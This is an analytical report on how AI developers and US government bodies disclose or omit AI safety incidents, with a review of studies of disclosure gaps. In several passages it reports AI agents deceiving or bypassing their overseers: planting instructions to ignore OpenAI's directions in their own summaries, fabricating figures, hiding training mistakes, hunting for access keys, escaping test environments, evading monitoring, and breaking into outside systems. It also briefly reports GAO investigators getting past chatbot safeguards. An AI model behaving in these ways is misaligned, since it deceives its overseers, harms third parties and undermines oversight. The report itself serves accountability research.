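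OpenAI had described the general behaviour, but the passage does not name any outside website or give the number of messages. A reader could easily take "external" to mean outside an agent's own test environment, as Artifactory was, and would have had no reason to imagine thousands of posts on someone else's wiki. The passage has the same weakness as the general disclaimers in model cards.

Whether this counts as selective omission depends partly on the date. If "weeks" before 5 September means at least two, OpenAI knew about the wiki when it published the August post. The fact was unfavourable and, I think, material. Whether it fell within the post's scope is debatable, because the post was about Hugging Face but included a section on the source of the unauthorised communication. The omission therefore meets most of the definition and comes closer than any other incident in the table. However,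 one item cannot show a bias, which was also true of Google's handling of government testing in 2025.

In 2026, Gemini hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test. According to Fischer and Presta, Google waited nearly two months to tell the public and did so only when the Wall Street Journal asked for comment. In 2025, Google had also named its outside testers only after TIME asked. These cases suggest that Google tends to wait for questions before disclosing, but two cases are too few to establish a pattern.

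If Google published nothing about Gemini's safety in those two months, it disclosed the incident late but did not omit it from a report. If it published a system card or a risk report for the model in that time and left the incident out, the case for selective omission would be much stronger. It also matters whether Google warned the three companies promptly. A developer has a good reason for public silence if it tells the victims at once and is waiting for them to repair a flaw, but not if it tells nobody until a newspaper asks.

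The RubyGems case can't be classified with any confidence. According to CNA, OpenAI acknowledged its agents' activity on RubyGems only after outsiders had reported it. OpenAI may have known about the activity and kept quiet, or it may not have noticed. It may also have noticed but thought the activity too trivial to mention, since it disputes that its agents did anything harmful.

### Six incidents and a new process

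On 16 September, OpenAI published reports on six incidents that nobody outside the company had brought up, and announced a procedure for publishing more (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*).

In one incident, an unreleased model slipped instructions into 27 of the summaries it wrote for itself to continue long tasks, including some instructions to ignore OpenAI's directions. In another, a model searched public code for other people's access keys and made up earnings figures when it couldn't find real ones. Models also hid their mistakes during training, used OpenAI's software store as a message board, and uploaded files to public websites, once despite instructions to use only local files. The earliest case dated from October 2025, about eleven months before the public learned of it.

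These reports are good evidence that OpenAI discloses some incidents that others had not already found. Several took place entirely inside the company, and outsiders would probably never have learned about them otherwise. They were also embarrassing because they showed models deceiving the people who train them.

None of the six cases OpenAI disclosed had significant consequences, according to Khaleej Times' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehaviour, vows transparency* (2026). The Medicare breach was not among them, although OpenAI had documented it at least five weeks earlier. A reader who had only these reports would have underestimated the seriousness of what the company's agents had done.

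OpenAI had two defences for leaving out the Medicare breach that day. First, it warned that the six reports were an initial set that did not cover all known cases or reflect the full severity of incidents, so a reader who took the warning seriously would have expected worse to follow. Second, Services Australia had confirmed the flaw only on 15 September and was still dealing with it, so announcing the breach could have invited other attackers.

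The second defence doesn't work for the post of 26 August. OpenAI had documented the Medicare breach by then too, and had not yet told Services Australia. In the post, OpenAI called the Hugging Face breach a "warning shot" and did not mention that another agent had entered a government system three weeks before it. The post's title limited its scope to Hugging Face, so the omission probably isn't selective in the strict sense. But readers were trying to decide whether that breach was a one-off, and OpenAI had relevant evidence that it didn't share. It could have written, without naming anyone, that its review had found other intrusions and that it would report them after informing the organisations concerned.

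Under the new process, any employee can flag a suspected incident. Safety and alignment staff then place it on one of three tracks.

| Track | When OpenAI will publish |
|---|---|
| Ready for disclosure | Within 6 business days |
| Minor investigation | Within 12 business days |
| Larger investigation, generally for complex cases that involve third parties | Later, with no fixed deadline in the published accounts |

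An incident doesn't need to have hurt anyone or be part of a pattern to qualify, which removes the excuse OpenAI gave for not disclosing the wiki. The company also says it will lean towards publishing when unsure how significant an incident is, and that it may issue a first notice before it finishes investigating. An employee who wants an incident published and is overruled can appeal to senior leadership.

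The deadlines would have done little for the cases that caused the most public concern. Hugging Face, the wiki, RubyGems and Medicare all involved third parties, so OpenAI could have put all four on the slow track. If it had instead put the Medicare breach on the 12-day track on 12 August, it would have had to publish by 28 August, almost two weeks before it wrote to Services Australia.

A slower track makes sense because publishing too early can expose a flaw that the victim hasn't repaired. That risk is also a reason to set a short deadline for notifying the victim privately. Kwon's promise in October to notify affected parties immediately would fill this gap, but he made it in a committee hearing, and OpenAI can freely withdraw it. OpenAI's leaders also still decide what is published, and employees can appeal only within the company.

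Kai Chen, who leads alignment research at OpenAI, told Axios that the company was acting voluntarily because the industry had no agreed standard for disclosure. That is true, and OpenAI's framework goes further than its earlier practice. OpenAI and Anthropic also told the Australian committee that they would welcome mandatory reporting.

Outsiders were the first to tell the public about the four OpenAI incidents that involved break-ins or misuse of other people's sites, while OpenAI was the first to publish the six mild ones. This pattern is only weak evidence that OpenAI concealed incidents that looked bad, because outside researchers and victims can usually discover only incidents that leave traces outside the company. Nobody at Hugging Face, for example, could have seen a model hide a mistake during training. Even a perfectly candid developer would produce some of the same pattern if it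 had to wait for the victims in serious cases.

### Tens of thousands of incidents

On 26 September, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop*, for Axios, that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models took steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic. Her unnamed sources said these included escapes from test environments, hijacked websites and attempts to get round monitoring. Many of the incidents were not yet public.

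The public had heard of far fewer incidents than this. That same week, Albanese spoke of "dozens" of cases in which AI agents had accessed information without authorisation, according to Anews' *Global AI companies investigating tens of thousands of security incidents* (2026). If the public knew of 30 incidents and the companies had 30,000, the public knew of one in a thousand.

The larger number includes failed attempts, and some came from tests in which staff deliberately try to make a model misbehave, so it doesn't follow that the companies were hiding 29,970 serious incidents. Mills's sources said that most of the incidents were not known to have caused harm outside the companies, but the companies hadn't finished investigating.

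What counts as one incident is also unclear. The Hugging Face breach involved hundreds of agents, and a company could record it as one incident or several hundred. The wiki takeover could be one incident or, if each post is counted separately, 17,000, which would be most of a total of 30,000.

Even an exact number of incidents would be hard to interpret without knowing how many times one could have occurred. Mills reports that developers run hundreds of thousands of tests on their models, or more. OpenAI says its review covered "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". Thirty thousand incidents would mean that models misbehaved in one of every ten runs if there were 300,000 runs, but in about one of every 33,000 if there were a billion. The first rate would suggest that developers have little control over their models, and the second that misbehaviour is rare but happens every day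 because developers run their models so often.

A customer who wants to run one agent needs to know the rate, but a government worried about intrusions also needs to know the absolute number, because even a very low rate produces many victims if developers run enough agents.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 gives an example of a useful figure, reporting that the model tried to leave its test environment or change the environment's settings in 1.5 per cent of runs. The tests were designed so that the model couldn't complete the task without escaping. The Russian report *OpenAI и Anthropic расследуют уже десятки тысяч инцидентов с поведением ИИ-моделей* (2026) adds that the usual safeguards were off and that Anthropic rated every case low in severity. In these cases the model crossed a weak barrier, changed nothing, stopped and reported what it had done.

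Those details show that the 1.5 per cent rate applies only to tests that tempt the model to escape, so it can't be used to predict 15,000 escapes in a million ordinary runs. In another simulated test, the model received what looked like login details for a public software registry and took potentially harmful actions in about half of the runs. It identified the situation as a possible test in a third of cases, so this rate may not apply to real work either. A single combined count of incidents would hide the difference between these two results.

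OpenAI's six reports lack this kind of context by design. The company warned readers not to treat them as evidence of how often its models misbehave. That warning was fair, because twenty-seven altered summaries would be much more alarming if OpenAI had checked a hundred than if it had checked a million.

The number of incidents a developer reports also depends on how thoroughly it searches. In the week before the Australian hearing, OpenAI said that it was reviewing around 50 petabytes of data with about 7,000 specialised chips, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day. If this review doubles the number of incidents OpenAI reports, its models may not be behaving any worse. A competitor that searched a tenth as much data might report far fewer incidents and look safer. Comparing developers by their published counts would penalise the one that searched more thoroughly and give the others a reason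 to search less.

By the time of the hearing, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide about security incidents involving its agents. This count is more informative because it excludes failures that stayed inside the company and has a clear unit, the notified organisation. The press had named perhaps a dozen of these organisations, so most of the known cases were still a private matter between OpenAI and the victims. Some victims may have asked for privacy, but publishing the total wouldn't have identified any of them.

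Anthropic, by contrast, gave the committee a figure to support a claim that nothing had happened. Dave Orr, its head of safeguards, said the company had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no unauthorised contact between its models and Australian government systems. Stating the size of the search makes this more convincing than a bare denial. Orr also disclosed that Anthropic doesn't keep some customers' data, so he couldn't say whether customers had used Claude on those systems.

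## How much company documents leave out, as measured by systematic studies

The incidents of 2026 show that developers sometimes leave things out, but not how often. To measure that, researchers need a list of what a document could have mentioned, taken from a source other than the document itself. Four studies from 2025 and 2026 compare what companies publish with news reports, older versions of the same document, or earlier promises.

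### AI incidents in securities filings

Chincholikar and Chawla (2026), in *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, started from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures drawn mostly from the news. It held 1,389 incidents dated between 2019 and 2026. They kept the 307 they could link to a US-listed company that had built or used the AI system. These involved 21 companies, and Alphabet, Meta, Tesla and Microsoft accounted for 238 of the incidents. The study can't assess private companies such as OpenAI because they don't make the filings that US-listed companies make.

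For each incident, Chincholikar and Chawla searched the reports the company filed with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) over the next 12 months. In four cases (1.3 per cent), the company described the incident specifically. In three more, it reported a lawsuit or investigation that followed but did not properly describe the incident. In 278 cases, they found only general language about the same kind of technology or harm, and in 22 they found nothing related.

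Even the general language often had little to do with the incident. A passage counted if it named either the kind of technology or the kind of harm, and only 84 of the 278 matched both. If a company's chatbot had invented a false story, for example, a warning about misinformation in its recommendation feed would have counted. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025) covers more than 30,000 SEC filings and finds that the share of companies mentioning AI risk rose from 4 per cent in 2020 to over 43 per cent in 2024, though many of the passages were generic.

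All 307 incidents were already public, which is how they got into the database, so it would be a mistake to conclude that companies concealed 98 per cent of them. Securities filings are meant to give investors the information they need, and Alphabet has little reason to tell its shareholders about one wrong answer from a chatbot. In 22 cases the listed company had only hosted someone else's content or AI use, or had no evident role.

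The incidents that did appear in the filings fit this explanation, because most of them cost a lot of money or led to legal proceedings. Zillow reported about $304 million in charges for closing a business that bought and sold homes by algorithm, and General Motors reported $478 million for restructuring Cruise. No legal consequences were mentioned for any of the 57 incidents involving errors by generative AI.

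In *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure*, Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues (2025) want the SEC to define which AI incidents are material. Their examples include systematic model failures, major outages and errors that force a company to compensate or help many customers. An isolated chatbot mistake would not qualify. Chincholikar and Chawla did not judge whether any incident was material, so we don't know how many of the 300 missing incidents belonged in the filings.

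Companies reported 2 of the 42 severe incidents and 4 of the 215 mildest. With so few cases, the higher rate for severe incidents could easily be chance. The study could have reliably detected a difference only if that rate had reached about 13 per cent.

The count of seven is also uncertain. A second coder disagreed with the classification of all three legal cases, and Chincholikar and Chawla put the total between five and seven. To check for missed disclosures, they read every relevant filing for 40 of the 300 incidents and found none. But 20 of the 40 came from the small group with no related language, so they checked only 20 of the 278 incidents with general language. Finding no misses in 20 is still compatible with a miss rate of up to 14 per cent, or about 39 overlooked disclosures. Even at that rate, about 85 per cent of the incidents would be absent from the filings.

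### Risks named in model cards

Few model cards describe risks, even though developers write them to describe a model's limits. Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, downloaded all 461,181 cards on Hugging Face in July 2024. Only 14 per cent had a section on risks or limitations. About 85 per cent of those sections contained nothing of substance, usually because the developer had not filled in the template's request for risk information. Only about 2 per cent of all cards therefore described a risk in any meaningful way.

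Rao and colleagues then sorted the risks in these cards into categories and did the same with 869 incidents from the AI Incident Database.

| Category | Share of risks named in model cards | Share of recorded harms |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxic content | 44% | 27% |
| Technical failures and limitations | 37% | 24% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 13% |
| Malicious use, such as fraud | 4% | 22% |
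| Privacy and security | 3% | 8% |

The largest gap is in malicious use, such as scams with faked videos of real people. Developers seem to write much more about how their model might fail than about how someone might misuse it.

These are shares of a total, so a developer that added ten warnings about bias to its card would lower the share for malicious use even if it removed nothing. Rao and colleagues also did not match each model's card with incidents involving that model. A developer may have left out a risk because it did not foresee it, which is not selective omission. The cards do not always reflect what a developer thinks about its own model either, since 96 per cent of the risk sections were exact copies of others.

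The sample also provides little evidence about the largest developers, because it excludes documents published outside Hugging Face, such as OpenAI's system cards. Chae and colleagues found many vague disclaimers in the site's 500 most popular cards, but empty sections are a more common problem across the whole site, and readers can at least see those.

### Changes to safety frameworks

A developer should know what it has changed in its own safety framework. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) measures how many of these changes developers point out. Louis Yiven Zhu of the Oxford Internet Institute collected the public versions of twelve developers' frameworks. Seven of the developers had published more than one version.

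Zhu compared twelve pairs of consecutive versions, tracing each commitment in the older text to its counterpart in the newer one. Zhu ignored rewording and counted a change as material if it altered what the commitment covered, what triggered it, who had to act, how binding it was, what the developer would disclose or what followed from a test result. For each material change, Zhu then asked whether someone who read only the developer's account of the revision, such as a changelog or announcement, would learn that the commitment had changed and in which direction.

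| Developer | What changed | The developer's account | Zhu's classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | It would no longer hold back every model that tests as high-risk, and could release one with sufficient safeguards | The changelog gives the old rule and the new one | Announced |
| Microsoft | It would discuss improvements to its framework every twelve months instead of every six | It was "adjusting the update cadence" | Partly announced |
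| Google DeepMind | Its threshold for AI that speeds up AI development lost the example of doubling the 2020–2024 rate | It had "sharpened" its capability levels | Partly announced |
| OpenAI | A promise to keep enabling outside research and government access became a discretionary clause on third-party evaluation | None of the changelog's twelve items mentions it | Silent |

Developers published accounts of eight of the twelve revisions. Those eight contained 392 material changes, of which developers announced 140, partly announced 134 and did not mention 118. They therefore omitted 30 per cent of the changes, or 64 per cent if partly announced changes count as omissions. xAI published no account of the other four revisions, and Zhu left their 88 material changes out of both rates. Including them would raise the rates to 43 and 71 per cent.

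Developers also replaced nine files with altered text at the same web address or under the same version label. Two of these replacements made material changes, so people who downloaded the same framework in different weeks could have read different commitments.

Selective omission also requires a bias towards leaving out unfavourable facts, and this is the only one of the four studies that tests for that bias. Excluding newly added commitments, three quarters of the material changes weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. Developers did not fully announce 70 per cent of these changes, compared with 52 per cent of the changes that strengthened a commitment.

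That difference comes almost entirely from the partly announced changes. Developers left 33 per cent of weakenings and 30 per cent of strengthenings unmentioned, a gap that could easily be due to chance. So the evidence suggests that developers describe weakenings more vaguely, but not that they omit them more often. The statistical test for the larger gap treats each change as independent, but a developer writes one changelog for a whole revision. There were only eight changelogs, so the evidence of a bias is weaker than the number of changes suggests.

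When Anthropic announced version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the policy's largest revision, it explained at length why it was giving up its unilateral promise to pause. But it did not mention dropping a commitment to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. It left 27 of the revision's 86 material changes unmentioned and only partly announced another 31. Anthropic published marked-up copies showing every edit for five of its seven revisions, but not for this one.

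The classification involves a lot of judgement. Zhu was the only person who coded the changes. Claude models helped with the first round of coding and did all the later independent checks, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, is one of the developers in the study. A recheck of disputed cases cut the share of unmentioned changes from 53 to 30 per cent, while the broader measure fell only from 67 to 64. Counting whole sections of a framework instead of single commitments would lower the two rates to 20 and 49 per cent.

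These changes were not secret, but finding them means comparing dozens of commitments across both versions by hand, which few readers will do. Anthropic has withdrawn three earlier versions of a separate compliance document, so outsiders can read its list of changes but can't check it against the old text. Zhu notes that California and the EU already require developers to explain their revisions, though neither requires a list of every changed commitment.

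### Scores for keeping promises

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scores 16 companies on the promises they made from 2023 onwards. The average was about 53 per cent, with OpenAI highest at 83 and Apple lowest at 13. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, the learned numbers that would let a thief run a copy of the model. The average there was 17 per cent. Eleven companies scored zero, so the other five averaged about 54.

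The scores rest on public information, so a company with excellent security would score zero if it published nothing about it. A company that published a detailed security policy would keep its full score if its weights were later stolen and it told nobody, but the scorers might mark it down if it disclosed the theft.

According to the same paper, the promises were often vague and nobody set up a way to monitor them. More than two years later, what the companies had done to keep them was still "highly uncertain based on public information". The 47 points missing from the average are a mix of broken promises, kept promises that nobody documented, and promises too vague to score confidently.

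### Incidents that appear in no public record

Together, the first three studies suggest that companies write far more readily about categories than about particulars, whether the subject is a risk, an incident or a change to a commitment. Someone who read only the companies' documents would learn what kinds of things might go wrong, but not much about what had gone wrong. *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (2025) classifies 202 privacy and ethical incidents, partly by who disclosed them, and finds that developers and users report too few incidents.

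The studies don't yield a general omission rate. The figures for incidents missing from securities filings (98 per cent) and framework changes not fully announced (64 per cent) measure different things, so averaging them would be meaningless.

All four studies also compare one public record with another, so they miss anything that appears in neither. If a listed company had 100 incidents, ten reached the news, and its filings described all ten, it would score perfectly under Chincholikar and Chawla's method, although the public knew nothing about the other 90. This gap may be large. The AI Incident Database held 1,597 records in July 2026, far fewer than the tens of thousands of incidents that Axios reported two months later.

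The studies also can't show what the documents' writers knew. Zhu comes closest, because a developer at least has both versions of its own framework.

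## Whether government assessments of AI developers face the same risk

A government testing body doesn't sell AI models, so it has less to lose than the developer from a bad test result. It may also see models before any customer does. Its reports could therefore fill some of the gaps that developers leave. But a government report can omit bad news as easily as a system card can if four conditions hold: the body depends on developers for access to their models, its political superiors have an interest in what it finds, it can cite secrecy as a reason to leave things out, and nobody routinely compares its reports with its files. Even then, readers may trust the report more than a system card because it comes from a government.

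Most of the evidence comes from the United States, where the government's testing office stopped publishing its work in 2026.

### The halt in American publication

The office is part of the Commerce Department and was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) at the start of the year. On 5 May, the department announced that Google, Microsoft and xAI would submit new models for security tests before releasing them. By the following Monday, the announcement was no longer on the department's website, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026). Neither the department nor the White House immediately explained why.

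On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity. The following week, Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a reprinted Wall Street Journal story, reported that National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and other officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while the government implemented the order. It also reported that White House officials had made CAISI remove the May announcement. Both claims come from unnamed sources. The White House spokeswoman quoted in the story praised Cairncross's work but didn't address the instruction.

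The evidence that CAISI stopped publishing is stronger than the evidence that the White House ordered it to. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) states the halt as fact and dates the first questions from Congress to August. But Ted Budd, a Republican senator, had already asked the White House on 30 June to let CAISI publish its research as far as possible, according to the Office of Senator Budd (2026).

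On August 3, five Democratic senators asked for an unclassified account of how the administration decides to limit access to advanced models, with a classified annex if necessary. MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight* reports that the administration had forced Anthropic to cut off foreign users of its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. Ten days later, Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, wrote to the Commerce Secretary about CAISI's lack of a permanent leader and its reduced reporting on Chinese models.

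By then the administration had also finished a voluntary framework for reviewing advanced models before release, but had not published it. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act and sued on 1 September (Allen 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). On 30 October the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found, despite an agreement the two sides had reached in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

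On 8 November, the Associated Press reported, citing two anonymous former government officials, that officials at the testing office had been asked to report informally to a White House office. The testing office, by then the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), still had no permanent leader. One director had lost the job within days in April, and his replacement had resigned after a few months.

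### Access to the models

No law obliges an American developer to give CAISI a model, and under the June order developers may volunteer their models for up to 30 days before release. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that the framework is supposed to set the confidentiality and nondisclosure terms for this access. Before it starts testing, the government may therefore have promised not to publish certain findings. Outsiders can't tell what it has promised, because the framework is secret.

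Developers don't seem to have caused the American halt, though. In every account of it, the pressure came from the White House. OpenAI publicly called for CAISI to have more resources and responsibilities, and according to the Wall Street Journal's sources, it and other companies pressed officials to preserve the unit's power. They may simply have preferred CAISI to an intelligence agency that could delay their releases.

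The UK's AISI also lacks regulatory powers, but some of its unfavorable findings about named models have still become public. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable both list several vulnerabilities found by AISI but none found by CAISI. AISI has more than three times CAISI's staff and almost six times its funding, so it may have found more. CAISI may also have found vulnerabilities but kept them confidential, or the developers may have left them out.

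This comparison shows that a body without legal powers can criticise the companies it depends on. AISI's findings may still not reach the public in full, because the developers wrote those cards. If AISI reported ten weaknesses to a developer and the card described four, a reader of the card would see four accurate findings and think well of both AISI and the developer. A separate AISI report would help only if AISI were free to include the other six.

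GAO, Congress's auditor, avoided the problem by testing products that anyone can use. In spring 2026 its investigators covertly tested Claude, Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT, as MeriTalk (2026) reports. They randomly assigned two of the chatbots to a scenario involving a mass-casualty bomb and two to an attack on the electrical grid. All four refused some requests or triggered other safeguards, such as account suspensions. The investigators got past these safeguards and obtained usable information from each chatbot in less than 12 hours. They combined it with outside sources and their own experience, and concluded that the resulting plans were largely viable.

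GAO needed no developer's permission for any of this, but it could test only what the companies had already released. An investigator with an ordinary account would not have discovered the agents' message board at OpenAI. To assess unreleased models and internal incidents, a government body needs either the developer's cooperation or the power to demand records.

### What the superiors want

In 2025, CAISI evaluated three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. In the press release, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". The summary of the results contained a slightly more careful claim, that the best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on "almost every" benchmark, which implies at least one exception.

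The release contained serious findings. When testers used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. Lutnick's enthusiasm doesn't make those numbers wrong, but it raises the question of whether he would have been as keen to publish results that favoured DeepSeek. The administration's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to publish evaluations of Chinese models. If CAISI published only those, its reports would make American models look safer than the evidence justified.

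The administration's interests also conflict. The Wall Street Journal reports that Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent pushed for model evaluations to give security more weight, while the White House adviser David Sacks warned that overzealous testing could slow deployment. An alarming result would support Cairncross and Bessent's position and embarrass Sacks. So CAISI's superiors have reasons to interfere with a report, but we can't assume they would always want the model to look safe.

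Some people think moving the testers closer to the president could bring the office prominence and perhaps funding, Associated Press reports. CAISI's treatment earlier in the year gives this view some support. According to Transformer, the office seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before the government took it offline, but its evaluations had little influence on the decision. Accurate reports won't prevent much harm if nobody in power reads them. Britain's experience also suggests that testers can have political connections and still criticise developers, since AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, advises the prime minister on AI.

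The problem with the reported American arrangement is that it is informal. If the law required a White House official to approve each assessment, readers would know who had approved it, and Congress could ask that official what had changed. When staff report informally, someone can discourage a finding by phone before anyone writes it down. There is no published evidence that this has happened at CAISSI, but critics quoted by the Associated Press worry that it could.

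### The national security reason

The White House has a good argument for keeping part of its testing secret. A benchmark that measures how well a model can break into computers may reveal which attacks the government can detect. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, accepts that classifying the benchmark keeps adversaries from learning this, although she criticises the order's secrecy in general. Under the order, the threshold at which a model becomes subject to the framework is also classified.

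But this reason, like developers' worries about attackers, applies more to bad results than to good ones. An official is much more likely to classify a finding that a model broke into a power station than a finding that it failed to, so even an honest official would remove more bad results than good ones.

Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) says that the Pentagon's independent weapons testing office removed all its public reports from its website, including some that had been available for years. A defence official said this was because adversaries could use AI to build profiles of American military weaknesses from the reports. That may be true, but the same reasoning would justify hiding almost any report that a weapon doesn't work, and the office is legally required to publish its annual reports.

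Like a developer, a testing body can usually publish a result without the method. The DeepSeek evaluation used some private benchmarks, but CAISI still published its comparisons. GAO published what its investigators achieved with the four chatbots but withheld the prompts. A few results may be dangerous even without the method, for example if a hostile government could learn from them which unreleased model to steal. That would justify delaying or omitting those results, but it is a weak reason to stop publishing altogether.

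The security argument is broadest in the freedom of information case. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises the index the government gave Protect Democracy.

| Records | Pages | Grounds for withholding |
|---|---|---|
| The framework itself, dated 31 July | 7 | National security, a law on sharing cybersecurity information, and privilege |
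| A draft executive order, cited for the framework's legal authority | 7 | Privilege, which covers presidential communications, internal deliberations and legal advice |
| 28 messages naming "trusted partners" with early access to a model | 46 | National security, the same cybersecurity law, and confidential business information |

The government said that it could not release any part of the 60 pages. Its position on the framework is awkward because Trump's June order designated the benchmark as classified but not the framework. The White House had also previewed the framework to selected technology companies, according to Semafor. Neither fact proves that the document contains no secrets, since officials can classify material later and can share secrets with people they trust. But TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* quotes a White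 House spokesperson who, before the refusal, defended the secrecy by saying that the government need not broadcast information "just because things are unclassified." That defense sounds more like a preference for privacy than a fear of grave damage.

The government claims no national security exemption for the record on legal authority. By 6 November, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on any of the claimed grounds.

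### Who checks the government

Hickok points out that the June order requires no unclassified summary for Congress and gives GAO no role. As a result, nobody outside the executive branch has the job of comparing an assessment with the test results behind it.

Senators from both parties wrote letters, a nonprofit sued, and more than two dozen organisations from the left and right asked the White House to release the framework. These efforts forced the government to admit how many records it was withholding. But by early November, five months after the reported halt, they hadn't got the framework released or restarted CAISSI's publications.

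Congress will have stronger tools in January, when Democrats take control of both houses. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that incoming committee chairs have promised investigations into AI companies and their ties to the White House. A committee could subpoena CAISSI's unpublished assessments. It could also ask GAO to review CAISSI's files, as Senator Maggie Hassan did when she requested the chatbot tests. These checks would be occasional, though, and would depend on who controls Congress.

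Developers provide another check on government reports because they have good reason to object when one is too harsh. OpenAI, for example, asked GAO to clarify where details in the attack plans had come from, and GAO pointed to further information on its methods. But developers are unlikely to complain that a report left out one of their failures, so a report can still be incomplete after they have scrutinized it.

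The fourth premise is true as stated, because the checks that exist aren't routine. Its importance varies by country and by body. AISI's findings at least appear next to the developer's own results, so a knowledgeable reader can compare them.

### Open withholding and silent omission

A gap in a government assessment, as in a developer's report, misleads readers less if they know about it. Readers know much more about some gaps in the American assessments than about others.

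| What is missing | What readers know about the gap |
|---|---|
| GAO's prompts and methods, and which chatbot produced which result | GAO withheld them openly |
| The framework and related records | After a lawsuit, the government listed 30 records with its grounds for withholding each |
| The Pentagon's weapons test reports | They exist, and an official gave a reason for removing them |
| CAISSI's assessments since June | Testing reportedly continues, but there is no public list of assessments |
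| Censorship and propaganda results for Chinese models | Readers would notice only by comparing new work with the 2025 evaluation |

GAO's omissions do little harm. It named the four chatbots and reported that all four had supplied usable information, so customers can tell that the finding applies to the product they use. They can't tell which chatbot did worst, but GAO agreed with Anthropic that GAO had run too few trials to compare them. Naming them in the detailed findings might therefore have misled readers more than leaving the names out.

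The index of framework records is also useful, though it reveals little of their contents. However, it can list only the records that the search found. Protect Democracy had also asked for the terms on which companies join GOLD EAGLE, the government's AI security clearinghouse, and the index lists no such record. There may be no written terms, or the search may have missed them.

The last row comes closest to selective omission inside a government report. In 2025, CAISI found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as American models did. Khanna (2026) complained in August that CAISI had recently stopped publishing this kind of information. His complaint relied on press reports, according to *Khanna Raises Alarm Over Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (House Select Committee on the CCP, 2026).

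Whether this was selective omission depends on whether CAISI ran the censorship tests again. If it did and left out the results, it withheld a material finding that readers of its earlier work would have expected to see. If it stopped running the tests, it had no finding to omit, though it should have announced the change. The missing results would probably have been unflattering to Chinese developers, so it would be odd for an administration eager to praise American AI to suppress them. Officials might not have wanted to offend Beijing, or a small staff might have decided to concentrate on cybersecurity.

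A complete halt in publication is easier to interpret than a partial one. Suppose one in five tested models has a serious weakness. While the office publishes nothing, a missing assessment is no evidence about a particular model, so readers should keep their estimate at 20 per cent. If the office then resumes publishing but releases 90 per cent of its clean assessments and only half of the bad ones, 10 bad models and 8 clean ones out of every 100 tested would have no published assessment. A tested model without a published assessment would then have a 10 in 18, or 56 per cent, chance of having a serious weakness.

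Readers can make that calculation only if they know which models the office tested. The announcement that disappeared in May had at least listed the companies that agreed to tests. After models are released, CAISI could restore some of this information by listing the ones it tested, without publishing the results. Until it does, readers shouldn't treat its silence about a model as approval. The White House wrote in June that "we are NOT conducting oversight of all new models", in a post quoted in PBS's *Trump signs executive order*.

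### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump's administration now has to judge whether companies keep promises that he signed alongside them. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces the four commitments. Each company will:

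1. run "robust internal controls" that monitor its models during training and deployment for risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and ensure that they do not hack or enter systems in unintended ways;
2. give an internal team the power to ensure that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems;
3. work with an independent external auditor or evaluator to assess the controls;
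4. designate an independent committee of its board to receive reports from the internal teams and the auditors, and to ensure that the company fixes what they find.

The reports go to the company's own board, and none of the four commitments requires the company to send them to the government or publish them. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the government does not appoint a common auditor or specify a single way of testing. An auditor may also not be independent of the company that hires it.

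Trump called the Accord "morally binding". He suggested that about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise" and promised to name someone to oversee it, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*. But the White House announced no way to enforce the Accord, as Duball observed in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. By 8 November, the White House still hadn't said how it would monitor the companies.

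Members of the administration's AI task force met the companies on 3 December and set some dates, according to a White House statement reported by CNA (2026).

| Deadline | Milestone |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor to monitor model safety |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for putting internal controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
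| 31 January 2027 | "Aim to" have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

These dates make the Accord easier to check, since a company either has an auditor on 31 December or it doesn't. But all five milestones concern whether a procedure exists, so a company could meet every one while its agents were breaking into other people's servers. The January dates are also poorly coordinated, since a board committee that met early in the month might review compliance with standards the company hadn't finished writing.

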